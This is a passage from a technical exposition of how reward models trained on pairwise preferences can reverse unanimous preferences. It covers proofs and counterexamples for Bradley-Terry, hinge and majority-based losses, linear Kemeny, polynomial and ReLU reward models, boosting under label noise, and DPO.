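The proof begins with the three original responses. Let p be the majority's share of the voters, with p above one half and below 1. With only a, b and c, the model can choose the rewards of a and b freely, because there are two weights to set. The majority share is the same for all three pairs. Convexity then implies that moving b's reward to the midpoint between those of a and c cannot increase the loss. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the best rewards are therefore 2x for a, x for b and 0 for c, where x satisfies

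σ(x) + σ(2x) = 2p.

When p is above one half, x is positive. These rewards correspond to the weight vector (x, 0), which gives the second feature no weight. With a majority of two thirds, the vector is about (0.468, 0).

Next, the proof adds the copies with ε equal to zero, so they coincide with the originals. Every comparison among a, b and c now appears four times, once for each combination of original and copy. The three comparisons between an original and its own copy add a constant, because every weight vector gives the same reward to two responses with the same features. The total loss is four times the previous one plus this constant, so its minimiser is still (x, 0).

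When ε is positive, the reward of c' minus the reward of c is ε(−θ₁ + δθ₂). At the weight vector (x, 0), this is −xε, which has the wrong sign. It remains to show that the minimiser stays close to (x, 0) when the copies move a short distance.

Ge and colleagues first show that the minimiser cannot be arbitrarily large. A weight vector of zero has an average loss of 15 ln 2, or about 10.4, because there are 15 pairs. If the gap between a and b or between b and c is very large in either direction, the labels from at least one group push the loss on a single pair above 15 ln 2. With a majority of two thirds, any gap above about 31 is too large. The search can therefore ignore weight vectors outside a bounded region for every value of ε.

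Within that region, the loss changes continuously with θ and ε. Berge's maximum theorem, a standard result on how the solutions to an optimisation problem vary with its parameters, then implies that the minimisers for small ε are close to (x, 0). For small enough ε, they all give c a higher reward than c'. Every weight vector that gives c' at least as high a reward as c has a loss that exceeds the minimum by at least some fixed amount.

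This proves the violation of PO. PMC fails too, because the weight vector (1, 2/δ) produces the majority's ranking but the fit does not. With a two-thirds majority, three voters are enough for the construction.

The published proof contains an error in the majority's weight vector, which it gives as (1, 1). A footnote gives the reward of c' under these weights as (1 − δ)ε, but the reward is actually −ε + δε = −(1 − δ)ε, which is negative. Voters with these weights would prefer c to c', so the pair would not be unanimous. Using (1, 2/δ) instead gives c' a reward of ε and produces the required ranking. No other step changes, because the loss depends on the voters' rankings, not their weights. Nasipuri and colleagues note in a footnote that one value of θ in the proof is incorrect but can be corrected, though they do not specify which one.

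The correction affects how much the theorem shows. If no weight vector produced the majority's ranking, a critic could blame the features, as in the example about answer length. PMC would also not apply, since it only requires rankings that the model can achieve.

The continuity argument shows that some small ε works, but gives no bound on its size. For the Bradley-Terry loss, a two-thirds majority and δ = 0.5, direct calculation shows that the reversal persists until ε reaches about 0.45. c' is then at about (−0.45, 0.22), half as far from c as b is from a. The reversed pair is therefore much less similar than in the four-response example, where the limit is 0.026. The larger example has 14 divisive pairs instead of five. Its fitted weights start from (0.468, 0), which puts no weight on the only feature in which c' exceeds c.

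### Why three responses are not enough

Hollender and Kraiczy reduce the number of responses to four by copying only one of them, as in the example above. They also explain why three responses whose feature vectors do not lie on a line cannot produce a reversal when every voter compares every pair. Three responses have two independent gaps in reward, and the difference vectors point in two independent directions, so for any pair of gaps there is a θ that produces it. The linear model can then match every fit that a model with free scores could reach, and the Borda argument guarantees PO.

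Three responses on a line also cannot produce a reversal if the voters are linear. The difference vectors are all multiples of one vector, so each voter ranks the responses in order along the line or in the reverse order. If the voters agree on any pair, they agree on all of them, and the fit follows their common ranking. With linear voters and complete data, four is therefore the smallest number of responses that can produce a reversal.

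The argument about independent gaps extends to more features. A set of responses is safe if none of the difference vectors from one chosen response to the others is a linear combination of the rest. With d features, this is possible for at most d + 1 responses. A reward model with many features could therefore avoid the problem on a small data set, but Nasipuri and colleagues note that in practice responses far outnumber features.

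A linear model with too few features to score every response freely can still be able to produce the correct order. In the four-response example, free scores put a first, b and c' tied, and c last. The linear model can produce a ranking compatible with those scores, a, b, c', c, but minimising the loss still selects a, b, c, c'.

### Unanimous preferences about responses outside the data

Reversing two nearly identical responses can matter even though users would hardly notice which of them the model prefers. Developers train reward models to score responses that are not in the data, and the same θ applies to those responses too.

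A linear voter's preference between two responses depends only on the direction of their difference vector, so anyone who prefers c' to c also prefers every response further from c in the same direction. In the four-response example, both groups value (−10, 10) at 10 and c at 0. As ε approaches zero, however, the fitted reward of (−10, 10) is about 1.9 lower than that of c, more than twice the widest gap among the training responses. The model predicts that (−10, 10) would win only 13% of comparisons with c.

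This would have a large effect on a language model trained with that reward. With a temperature τ of 0.25 and a vanishing ε, the optimal policy would multiply the original odds of c against (−10, 10) by about 2,000. With ε = 0.01, the gap in reward is 1.2 and the factor is a little over 100.

The size of these figures depends on how far the example extrapolates. All the training responses have features between −ε and 2, so (−10, 10) is far outside their range, and real voters' rewards may not stay linear over such a distance. A response at (−1, 1) is closer to the training data, and it still scores about 0.19 lower than c even though every voter prefers it. If every voter compared c directly with either of these responses, the difference vector would be much longer than the one between c and c', so the comparison would have more influence on the fit.

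To cover cases like these, Hollender and Kraiczy define a stronger version of PO that applies to the whole feature space. Let v₁, ..., vₙ be the voters' weight vectors. A direction x is unanimous if vᵢ · x > 0 for every voter i. If the feature vector of response a minus that of response b equals such an x, every voter prefers a to b. The stronger condition requires θ · x > 0 for every unanimous direction x, whether or not x appears in the data.

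In the four-response example, the unanimous directions lie between (0, 1) and (−2, 1), which are about 63 degrees apart. The limiting weight vector (0.355, 0.165) gives the wrong sign to those within 38 degrees of (−2, 1), or about three fifths of the range.

A fitted reward can order every unanimous pair in the data correctly and still reverse other unanimous pairs. When ε is just above 0.026, the fit ranks c' above c, so it satisfies PO on all four responses. But its weights are close to (0.285, 0.285), so it still gives a lower reward to moves in any direction between (−1, 1) and (−2, 1), which both groups prefer. For example, both groups prefer a response at (−3, 2) to c, but its reward is about 0.28 lower. An audit that checked only the unanimous pairs in the training data would miss these errors.

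### When a weight vector respects every unanimous direction

A simple condition determines whether a given θ can reverse any unanimous preference. Suppose that at least one unanimous direction exists and θ is not zero. Then θ respects every unanimous direction exactly when it is a non-negative combination of the voters' weight vectors:

θ = λ₁v₁ + ... + λₙvₙ, with every λᵢ at least zero.

One half of the proof is immediate. If θ has this form and x is a unanimous direction, then θ · x is the sum of the terms λᵢ(vᵢ · x). This sum is positive because every vᵢ · x is positive, no λᵢ is negative, and at least one λᵢ is positive, since θ is not zero.

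For the other half, suppose θ is not a non-negative combination of the voters' weight vectors. These combinations form a cone, a set that contains every non-negative multiple of each of its members. Let q be the point in the cone closest to θ, and let y = q − θ, so that y points from θ towards the cone.

- For every voter, vᵢ · y is at least zero. If it were negative, adding a small multiple of vᵢ to q would give another point in the cone that was closer to θ.
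- The product θ · y is negative. Since q is also the closest point to θ on its own ray from the origin, q · y is zero. As θ = q − y, it follows that θ · y = −|y|², which is less than zero.

The vector y is almost the required counterexample, but vᵢ · y can be zero, so some voters may be indifferent to it. To remove these ties, take any unanimous direction z and let x = y + tz for some positive t. Every voter strictly prefers x, because vᵢ · x is at least t(vᵢ · z). If t is small enough, θ · x is still negative, so x is a unanimous direction that θ reverses, which completes the proof.

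This argument is a version of Farkas' lemma, a basic result on systems of linear inequalities. Harsanyi's theorem in welfare economics derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from a similar condition. The assumption that a unanimous direction exists is necessary, because two voters with exactly opposite weight vectors agree about nothing, so every θ meets the condition trivially.

Applied to the four-response example, the condition shows what is wrong with the fitted weights. The vectors (1, 2) and (−1, 0) are independent, so there is only one way to write the limiting θ as a combination of them:

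(0.355, 0.165) ≈ 0.083 × (1, 2) − 0.273 × (−1, 0).

Because the second coefficient is negative, the fitted reward for any response is a small positive multiple of the larger group's valuation minus a larger multiple of the smaller group's valuation. Appealing to the smaller group therefore lowers a response's reward, even when the larger group also likes it. In a direction near (−2, 1), the larger group gains very little and the smaller group gains a lot, so the negative term outweighs the positive one.

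The groups have opposite preferences among a, b and c, and a negative weight on the smaller group's valuation helps the model reproduce the majority's choices. The labels in those comparisons record which response each group prefers, but not which features both groups value. Many weight vectors fit the disputed comparisons about equally well, and some lie outside the cone.

By contrast, the average of the voters' weight vectors is always in the cone. Here the average is (1/3, 4/3), which ranks the responses a, b, c', c and respects every unanimous direction. A developer who knew the individual weight vectors could use this average or any other weighted average of them. But pairwise comparisons give only limited information about the direction of each voter's weight vector and none about its length. Minimising the pooled Bradley-Terry loss does not estimate the individual vectors, and the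 minimiser need not be a non-negative combination of them.

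## Other losses: hinge loss, weight penalties, majority votes and error counts

Ge and colleagues show that most standard losses allow these reversals too if the reward stays linear. Two more radical changes to the loss also fail to prevent them. One fits only the majority's choice on each pair, and the other counts wrongly ordered pairs regardless of the size of the gap.

### Which losses the theorem covers

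Let x be the reward of the rejected response minus the reward of the preferred one, so x is negative when the model orders a comparison correctly. Let ℓ(x) be the loss on that comparison. The theorem of Ge and colleagues applies if ℓ is never negative, is below ℓ(0) for some x, and is either convex and never decreasing as x grows, or strictly convex (convex with no straight stretches in its graph).

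| Loss | ℓ(x) | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | ln(1 + e^x) | Yes | Convex and increasing |
| Exponential | e^x | Yes | Convex and increasing |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 + x) | Yes | Convex and never decreasing |
| Squared | (1 + x)² | Yes | Strictly convex |
| Hinge without a margin | max(0, x) | No | No value below ℓ(0) |
| Linear | 1 + x | No | Negative for large correct gaps |
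| Error count | 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | No | Not convex |

A loss that the theorem doesn't cover can still have problems. With max(0, x), setting every weight to zero gives the minimum total loss of zero, but the reward is then zero everywhere and doesn't rank the options. The linear loss has no minimum unless something limits the weights.

The six-response construction also works for the hinge loss, which ignores any comparison that the model already gets right by a gap of 1 or more, if the majority's share is above two thirds and below 1. With a share of three quarters, the best weight vector for the original responses a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0) is (1, 0), which puts a gap of 1 between a and b and between b and c. Widening either gap would not reduce the majority's loss on that pair, but would increase the minority's. The vector (1, 0) gives c' = (−ε, δε) a reward of −ε, below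 c's reward of 0, although every voter prefers c'. As before, the fit changes little when the copies are close to the originals, so the reversal remains for small ε.

### Limiting the size of the weights

The theorem places no limit on the length of θ. In the single-voter example from the previous section, fixing that length at 1 was enough to put c below b. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this happens for any voter with weights (ε, 1), where ε is between 0 and 1, once c = (−δ, δ) is close enough to b. Since θ has length 1, as δ shrinks the loss for a over c approaches the loss for a over b, and the loss for c over b approaches ln 2 whatever the direction of θ. The total approaches 2 ln(1 + e^(−θ₁)) + ln 2, which is lowest at θ = (1, 0). For small δ, the fitted θ is close to that vector, so c's reward is about −δ and c ranks below b.

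The reversal disappears if θ is allowed to be long enough. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, as before, the fit orders b and c correctly once θ can be longer than about 7.5. At that length the best vector is about (5.3, 5.3), and the loss on each of the two comparisons with a has fallen to 0.005. The small gap between c and b affects the direction of θ only once there is so little left to gain on those comparisons.

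One can infer that weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, may have the same effect. In ordinary gradient descent, it amounts to adding a penalty of (λ/2)(θ₁² + θ₂²) to the loss, where λ sets the strength. In the example with δ = 0.01, the penalised fit reverses b and c when λ is above about 0.0009 and orders them correctly below that. For any fixed λ above zero, some smaller δ produces a reversal.

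A similar penalty on the squared scores was harmless when every response had a separate score. Here, ranking c above b requires θ₂ to be larger than θ₁, but a large θ₂ adds to the penalty and barely reduces the loss.

This inference concerns a single linear layer and three chosen responses, so it does not show how often weight decay causes reversals in real reward models. The effect of weight decay depends on the amount of data. If the loss is a sum over comparisons, repeating each comparison a thousand times has the same effect on the fit as dividing λ by a thousand.

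### Fitting the majority's choice on each pair

Ge and colleagues also consider a loss with one term for each pair, based on the majority's choice. If most voters prefer a to b, the pair contributes ℓ(r(b) − r(a)), whether the vote was 51 to 49 or 100 to 0.

They prove that minimising this loss satisfies PMC for any nondecreasing ℓ that takes some value below ℓ(0). Suppose some weight vector produces a ranking that agrees with every majority. Multiplying that vector by a large number widens all the gaps in the right direction, so every term approaches the lowest value of ℓ. Any other ranking gets at least one majority wrong, and the term for that pair is at least ℓ(0). With the logistic loss, the total for the majority's ranking can be made arbitrarily close to zero, while every other ranking has a loss of at least ln 2. The proof holds even if ℓ is not convex.

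The majority-based loss fixes the four-response example from the previous section. Minimising it gives the larger group's ranking, which puts c' above c, because no opposing labels remain to keep the weights small. However, the proof relies on unlimited weights. With one voter, the majority-based loss is the ordinary loss, so fixing the length of θ causes the same reversal as before.

### Why majority directions cannot protect unanimous pairs

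The majority-based loss still fails PO on some profiles. Ge and colleagues prove this for every rule that selects a linear ranking using only the direction of the majority on each pair. Voting theorists call these C1 rules.

Their construction has nine responses, each with four features. In the first four, u₁ to u₄, uᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so u₂ is (0, 1, 0, 0). The next four, −u₁ to −u₄, are their negatives. The ninth, s, is (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5).

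No linear reward can rank s first. The reward of s is one fifth of the sum of the four weights, so it is at most four fifths of the absolute value of the largest-magnitude weight. The corresponding u has a higher reward than s if that weight is positive, and the corresponding −u does if it is negative.

Now suppose five voters each rank one of the u responses first, s second, the other three u responses next, and the four negatives last, in reverse order.

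| Number of voters | Five highest-ranked responses, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | u₂, s, u₁, u₃, u₄ |
| 1 | u₃, s, u₁, u₂, u₄ |
| 1 | u₃, s, u₂, u₄, u₁ |
| 2 | u₄, s, u₁, u₂, u₃ |

Linear weights can produce all of these rankings. For example, the weights (0.3, 1, 0.2, 0.1) give u₂ a reward of 1, s a reward of 0.32 and u₁ a reward of 0.3, as the first voter requires.

In this profile, s beats u₁ by 5 to 0, u₂ by 4 to 1, and u₃ and u₄ by 3 to 2. It beats all the negatives unanimously. Among the u responses, majorities of 3 to 2 prefer u₁ to u₂, u₂ to u₃, u₃ to u₄ and u₄ to u₁, as well as u₁ to u₃ and u₂ to u₄.

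A C1 rule cannot distinguish the unanimous preference for s over u₁ from a 3 to 2 majority, because both votes have the same direction. Ge and colleagues give three more profiles with the same majority direction on all 36 pairs. In one, two voters rank u₁ first, two rank u₃ first and one ranks u₄ first, so everyone prefers s to u₂. In the other two, the unanimous preferences are for s over u₃ and for s over u₄.

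The four profiles have the same majority directions, so a C1 rule that breaks ties consistently must return the same ranking for all of them. That ranking puts some response above s. If that response is one of the u's, the rule reverses a unanimous pair in the profile designed for it. If it is one of the negatives, the rule reverses a unanimous pair in all four profiles.

For the majority-based logistic loss, direct calculation gives rewards of about 2.8 to u₁ and u₂ and about 1.9 to s. In the profile shown above, the fit therefore ranks u₁ above s, even though all five voters prefer s to u₁.

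No ranking agrees with every majority in the profile, because the majorities contain a cycle from u₁ through u₂, u₃ and u₄ back to u₁. In their main text, Ge and colleagues mistakenly say that such a ranking exists but that no weight vector can produce it. This error does not affect the proof. The theorem also applies to the basic form of their leximax Copeland rule, because that form uses only majority directions.

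### Counting disagreements

The Kemeny rule is a voting method that returns the ranking with the fewest disagreements, counting one disagreement each time a voter orders a pair differently. Ge and colleagues adapt it by considering only rankings that some weight vector can produce. Their linear Kemeny rule minimises the error count in the table of losses, so the theorem on convex losses does not cover it. The count does not depend on the size of a reward gap or the length of θ.

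Linear Kemeny satisfies PMC, because a ranking that agrees with every majority has the fewest possible disagreements on each pair. It also orders the near-copies in the four-response example correctly. But it fails PO, as Ge and colleagues show in a counterexample with 20 responses, seven features and six voters.

The features of the responses differ so much in size that the voters agree on the order of seven groups: {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5}, {6, 7, 8} and so on up to {18, 19, 20}. Within each group, the order depends only on which of two weights is larger. Response 1 has 2,000,000 in the first position and response 2 has 2,000,000 in the second, so 1 ranks above 2 exactly when θ₁ > θ₂. In each group of three, the middle response lies halfway between the other two, so a linear reward can only rank the group forwards or backwards. Ranking all seven groups forwards would require

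θ₁ > θ₂ > θ₃ > θ₄ > θ₅ > θ₆ > θ₇ > θ₁,

which is impossible. At least one group must run backwards.

All six voters prefer response 1 to response 2, so reversing these two adds 6 disagreements. Each voter ranks a different group of three responses backwards, so on each of a group's three pairs, five voters favour the forward order and one favours the backward order. Ranking a group backwards produces 15 disagreements, 12 more than the 3 produced by ranking it forwards.

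The way to break the cycle with the fewest disagreements is therefore to put response 2 above response 1. The weights (1, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2) do this with 24 disagreements, while any voter's own ranking has 30, even though it respects every unanimous pair. The reversal is serious because all six voters rank response 1 first among the 20 responses and the rule puts it second.

The three pairs in each group all test the same inequality between two weights, which therefore counts three times. The inequality θ₁ > θ₂ has unanimous support but counts only once. Under linear Kemeny, the length of a difference vector has no effect, but directions that appear often in the data still have more influence.

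### The loss and the restricted set of rankings

Comparing each rule with its unrestricted version helps separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the linear reward. The table assumes complete rankings, an odd number of voters and no limit on the weights.

| What the rule minimises | Every ranking available | Only linear rankings available |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry loss over all votes | Satisfies PO | Fails PO |
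| Bradley-Terry loss over majority choices | Satisfies PO | Fails PO |
| Number of disagreements | Satisfies PO | Fails PO |

The Borda argument proves the first entry, and Kemeny's rule satisfies PO in ordinary voting. For the majority-based loss, the win-total condition ranks responses by how many rivals they beat by majority. If everyone prefers a to b, then a beats b and every response that b beats, so a ranks higher.

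All three rules therefore reverse a unanimous pair only when they are restricted to linear rankings. But the restriction cannot be the only cause, because it still allows every voter's own ranking, which orders the pair correctly. The other cause is that each rule minimises a total across pairs, so improvements on some pairs can outweigh an error on a unanimous one.

The shape of the loss determines which unanimous pairs are vulnerable. The Bradley-Terry loss gives little influence to pairs with short difference vectors. The majority-based loss gives a unanimous pair no more influence than a narrowly decided one, and minimising an error count can misorder a unanimous pair if that avoids errors on several divisive ones. The shape matters even more in the single-voter example, where the fixed length causes a reversal under the Bradley-Terry loss but has no effect on the error count. Changing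 the loss can fix particular examples, but none of these changes guarantees PO for linear rewards.

### An earlier result about label noise

Researchers had a similar dispute about boosting, a method that combines simple classifiers into a weighted vote. Popular boosting algorithms such as AdaBoost choose the weights by minimising a convex loss and often perform poorly when some training labels are wrong. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that a broad class of convex losses has this weakness.

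They use four examples with two features, all with the correct label +1. One is at (1, 0), one at (γ, 5γ) and two at (γ, −γ), where γ is small and positive. The weight vector (1, 0) classifies all four correctly. Random noise then flips each label with some probability below one half. For every such probability and every loss in their class, some γ makes the loss-minimising weights misclassify both examples at (γ, −γ), which are half the data.

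When the loss is logistic, γ = 0.05 and a third of the labels are flipped, the minimiser is about (0.79, 1.41), which gives (0.05, −0.05) a score of −0.03. A large first weight increases the loss on the flipped labels at (1, 0), while the example at (γ, 5γ) pushes the second weight up. As Long and Servedio explain, a linear classifier has to choose between making many errors with a small loss each and a few with a large loss each.

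They also ran AdaBoost and two related algorithms on 100 artificial data sets with 4,000 examples and 21 two-valued features each, flipping 10% of the labels. A simple majority vote over the features correctly classified every example whose label had not been flipped, but the three algorithms' average training errors were 27% to 33%.

The mathematics is close to that of reward models. With a linear reward, each comparison is a labelled example whose features are the difference vector, so the Bradley-Terry loss is the logistic loss on these examples. A minority's votes affect the fit as flipped labels do, and the example at (1, 0) behaves like a divisive pair with a long difference vector.

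But random noise affects every example, including the ones that the fit gets wrong. In voting terms, Long and Servedio's result is about overruling a majority, so it is closer to a failure of PMC than of PO. They can also choose their four vectors freely, whereas the difference vectors in a complete set of comparisons depend on one another. For example, the difference between a and c is the sum of the differences between a and b and between b and c. So neither theorem follows directly from the other. Long and Servedio also require a differentiable loss, which excludes the hinge loss that Ge and colleagues cover.

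A later note, *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021), is closer to the single-voter example. Other researchers had proposed the linear loss because, when the length of the weight vector is limited, label noise does not change the classifier it produces. Long and Servedio showed that this classifier can be wrong on half of the data even when every label is correct. The misclassified example is close to the origin, at (γ, −2γ), and two examples at distance 1 from the origin largely determine the weights.

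Non-convex losses seem to help more with label noise than with unanimity. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments supporting the claim that BrownBoost, which uses a non-convex loss, can overcome such noise. Linear Kemeny also uses a non-convex loss, but it can still violate PO.

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that the linear model was the weakest part of Long and Servedio's example. They designed a boosting algorithm that minimises convex losses and can train decision trees and other models as well as linear classifiers. On Long and Servedio's data, the algorithm can fail with a linear classifier but learns the best possible predictor with the other models they consider, whatever the noise level. But they warn against blaming the model alone, because the failure depends on the combination of model, loss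 and algorithm.

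## Polynomial and neural-network reward models

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, with linear voters and the same loss, replacing the linear reward with a polynomial or a small neural network does not guarantee PO in either case. More flexible reward models are natural to try as a remedy for the reversals of linear rewards, because separate scores preserve unanimous preferences when the data are complete. Their ICLR 2026 abstract mentions only polynomials, and a later revision adds neural networks.

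### Principles as voters

The voters in their account are written principles, an idea inspired by Constitutional AI. In this Anthropic training method, a language model judges which of two responses better follows a principle such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Representing a principle by a weight vector relies on the linear representation hypothesis, according to which language models encode some high-level concepts as directions in their embedding space.

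Unanimity is more likely among a few principles than among many annotators, because each extra voter is another chance for someone to disagree. Suppose each voter independently favours the better of two responses with probability 0.9. Three voters will all favour it 73% of the time, but thirty will do so only 4% of the time. Real principles are not independent, so their wording also affects how often they are unanimous. Overlapping principles will often favour the same response, while helpfulness and harmlessness may favour different responses to most dangerous requests.

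Asking about one named principle at a time also reduces the noise from personal tastes, such as a liking for flattery. Complete data are more realistic here than with human annotators, because a judge model can easily compare the same pair under every principle. A reversal then means that a response can receive a higher reward than another despite being less helpful and more toxic.

### A bad data set for every polynomial degree

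With two features x and y, a polynomial reward of degree d is a weighted sum of all products of powers of x and y whose exponents add up to at most d. For d = 2, the terms are x, y, x², xy and y², plus a constant that has no effect on the ranking. The reward is still linear, but in a longer feature vector.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove (Theorem 1) that, for every fixed d, minimising the loss over such polynomials fails both PO and PMC, even with only two features and three voters. The result holds for the Bradley-Terry loss and any other loss that is strictly convex, differentiable and bounded below, and that penalises a wrong order (its slope at a tie is positive).

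The proof uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses. Let x measure helpfulness and y harmlessness, and suppose helpfulness has two votes and harmlessness has one. Call the responses c, c' and t₁ to tₙ, where n = d(d + 1). From best to worst, the rankings are

- helpfulness: tₙ, ..., t₂, t₁, c', c
- harmlessness: c', c, t₁, t₂, ..., tₙ.

The principles agree that c' is better than c and disagree about every other pair.

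As in the linear proof, the two responses in the unanimous pair start at the same point, here the origin. If each t could have its own score regardless of its features, with c and c' fixed at 0, the scores that minimise the loss would rise from t₁ to tₙ, following the helpfulness ranking because helpfulness has more votes. Hollender and Kraiczy choose features for which the simple reward −x − y equals these optimal scores. They place d + 1 responses on each of d parallel lines. For d = 2, direct calculation gives the following values, rounded to two decimals.

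| Response | Helpfulness x | Harmlessness y | Optimal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| c and c' | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t₁ (first line) | 1.27 | −1.54 | 0.27 |
| t₂ (first line) | 1.44 | −1.89 | 0.44 |
| t₃ (first line) | 1.62 | −2.24 | 0.62 |
| t₄ (second line) | 2.79 | −3.58 | 0.79 |
| t₅ (second line) | 2.97 | −3.94 | 0.97 |
| t₆ (second line) | 3.16 | −4.31 | 1.16 |

The reward −x − y gives more helpful responses lower scores when harmlessness is held constant. It still reproduces the majority's ranking because, along each line in these data, harmlessness falls by two units for every unit that helpfulness rises.

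The lines ensure that no other polynomial of degree d does equally well. Suppose two such polynomials give all the responses the same scores, with their constant terms set so that both are zero at the origin. Their difference has degree at most d and is zero at d + 1 points on each line, so it is zero everywhere on each line and contains a factor for each of the d lines. The product of these factors already has degree d, so the difference must be a constant multiple of it. None of the lines passes through the origin, but the difference is zero there, so the constant must be zero and the two polynomials are identical.

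The last step moves c' from the origin to (δ, δ), where δ is small and positive. Both principles now rank c' above c. The loss is convex in the polynomial's coefficients and changes continuously with δ, so for small δ the minimiser stays close to −x − y. It gives c' a reward of roughly −2δ, below c's reward of 0. PMC fails as well, because the reward x produces the majority's ranking exactly.

The extra terms don't help because they barely change the fit. A linear reward already achieves the best scores on the disputed comparisons, and changing the polynomial to separate c from c' would worsen many of those comparisons to improve one. The limiting reward, −x − y, reverses all the unanimous directions, since any gain in both helpfulness and harmlessness lowers it. In the earlier four-response example, the limiting reward reversed about three fifths of them.

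The construction does not depend on the exact positions of the responses. The minimiser varies continuously with the features, so the reversal survives if every response moves a little. However, the theorem does not show how often real embeddings resemble this arrangement.

### Networks with one hidden layer

Theorem 3 covers networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes max(0, ax + by + η), which is zero on one side of a line and rises steadily on the other. The network's output is a weighted sum of the unit outputs, plus a constant. The graph of a network with d units consists of flat pieces that meet along at most d lines. It has at most 1 + d + d(d − 1)/2 pieces, which is 4 for two units and 56 for ten.

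Hollender and Kraiczy again start with the unanimous pair at a single point and place the other responses so that a particular network reproduces the optimal scores. This network's reward depends only on x + y. It falls as x + y rises near the pair, and each successive piece is M times as steep as the one before.

The difficult part is to show that every other optimal network has the same slope near the pair. Each of the original network's d sloping pieces contains enough responses that at least three of them must lie in the same piece of any other optimal network. No three responses lie on a line, so the scores of these three determine the slope of that piece. The other network must therefore reproduce all d slopes. For all but finitely many values of M, it can do this only if its lines are parallel to those of the original network, which leaves no unit that could change the slope near the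 pair. Moving the preferred response by (δ, 2δ), an improvement under both principles, lowers its reward by about 3δ.

The theorem requires every network parameter to lie between −W and W, for some finite W. For polynomials, the loss is convex, so a minimiser inside a bounded region is a minimiser overall. A network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so without a bound, some distant parameter values might fit better, for example by producing a steep step between the two responses. The theorem states only that a suitable W exists for each width, but its proof works for any W large enough to allow the original network. A larger W allows steeper steps, so the two responses may need to be closer together for the reversal to occur.

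The theorem applies only to networks with the lowest loss in the allowed range, and gradient descent may not find one.

### Fixed models and fixed data sets

Both theorems fix the model first and then find a data set on which it fails. The bad data set grows with the model.

| Model | Adjustable parameters | Responses in the bad data set |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial of degree 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Polynomial of degree 2 | 5 | 8 |
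| Polynomial of degree 10 | 65 | 112 |
| Network with 2 hidden units | 9 | 27 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 41 | 1,683 |

If the data set is fixed first, a large enough model can avoid the reversal. A polynomial of degree seven can assign any scores to eight distinct responses, so on the eight responses above it would match the free-score fit and rank c' above c. The theorems therefore do not show that any particular data set would cause the reversal in a large reward model.

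The large model's reward may have to rise very steeply to match the free scores, though. In the eight-response example, free scores put c' a little over 0.5 above c. If δ is 0.01, the polynomial has to rise by that amount over a distance of about 0.014, while the simple reward −x − y falls by 0.02. Weight decay or early stopping could prevent such a steep rise, even in a model flexible enough to produce it.

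Positive results for large networks usually assume that the network can grow with the problem. Dong and colleagues show that a large enough ReLU encoder can give different features to any two responses that are more than a chosen distance apart, provided that similar responses vary continuously. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives an error bound for neural reward models that tightens with more comparisons, but the network must widen as the data grow. The bound also assumes that one smooth utility function generated all the preferences, which excludes the conflicts between voters that cause reversals in the theorems above.

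Modern reward models have billions of parameters and usually see only a few responses to each prompt, so they may well be flexible enough to score each training response separately. If so, the results on separate scores are the better guide, including the reversals that uneven questioning can cause. We can infer little from this flexibility about how the models rank new responses, since many functions with the same training scores rank other responses differently.

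Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their negative results extend to networks of any fixed depth and width on top of a frozen encoder, and to transformers of any fixed architecture, again with suitable bounds on the parameters. A proof would also fix the architecture before the data.

### What the encoder loses and what a single reward cannot fit

A richer encoder can distinguish more responses, but it may also expose more disagreement. Dong and colleagues separate these effects by splitting a reward model's excess loss. This is the model's loss minus that of an ideal predictor, which predicts exactly how often annotators prefer each response in every pair. The ideal predictor doesn't have to assign rewards, so it can match preferences that form a cycle.

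For a pair a and b, let p be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers a. Let q be the average of p over all the pairs that the encoder cannot distinguish from this one. With KL denoting the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

excess loss = average of KL(p, q) + average of KL(q, σ(reward of a − reward of b)).

The first term, which Dong and colleagues call the embedding loss, measures the information that the encoder discards. The second, the agreement cost, measures how far the remaining preferences are from any that the reward produces. The split is exact because the reward gives the same prediction for all pairs that the encoder treats alike, so only the average preference q within each group affects the second term.

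They illustrate this with a cycle in which two thirds of annotators prefer y₁ to y₂, two thirds y₂ to y₃ and two thirds y₃ to y₁. An encoder that distinguishes all three has no embedding loss, but the best reward gives them equal scores and has an agreement cost of about 0.057 per comparison. A coarser encoder gives y₁ and y₃ the same features. The average preference q is then one half for every pair, so the agreement cost is zero and the embedding loss is 0.057.

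The total in this example is the same for both encoders, which suggests a limit to the claim that richer representations can hurt. If the finer features determine the coarser ones and the score head can be any function, every reward available with the coarser encoder is also available with the finer one, so the lowest possible loss on the same data cannot increase. In experiments with synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot comparisons, Dong and colleagues found that the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they added dimensions, and that the total was often lowest at an intermediate number. Where the encodings are nested in this way, a rise in the total beyond that number probably comes from how they fitted or restricted the reward.

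Neither term measures violations of PO. An encoder that gives both responses in a unanimous pair the same features forces a tie, which violates strict PO and adds to the embedding loss. But in the four-response example with linear rewards, the feature vectors all differ, so the embedding loss is zero and the whole excess loss counts as agreement cost. This happens even though the majority preferences contain no cycle and free scores would keep the unanimous pair in order. With free scores and complete data, the agreement cost can be large without any reversal.

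### Direct preference optimisation

DPO trains the policy directly, but it minimises the same logistic loss. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives

reward of a = τ ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) + a constant,

where π is the policy being trained and π₀ is the starting model. The constant is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when two rewards are subtracted. If an annotator prefers a to b, the DPO loss is therefore

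ln(1 + e^(−τ[ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) − ln(π(b)/π₀(b))])).

If the policy can assign any positive probabilities, these implied rewards can take any values up to a constant. The weighted Borda result of Shirali and colleagues then implies that unanimous pairs keep their order under the sampling conditions given earlier.

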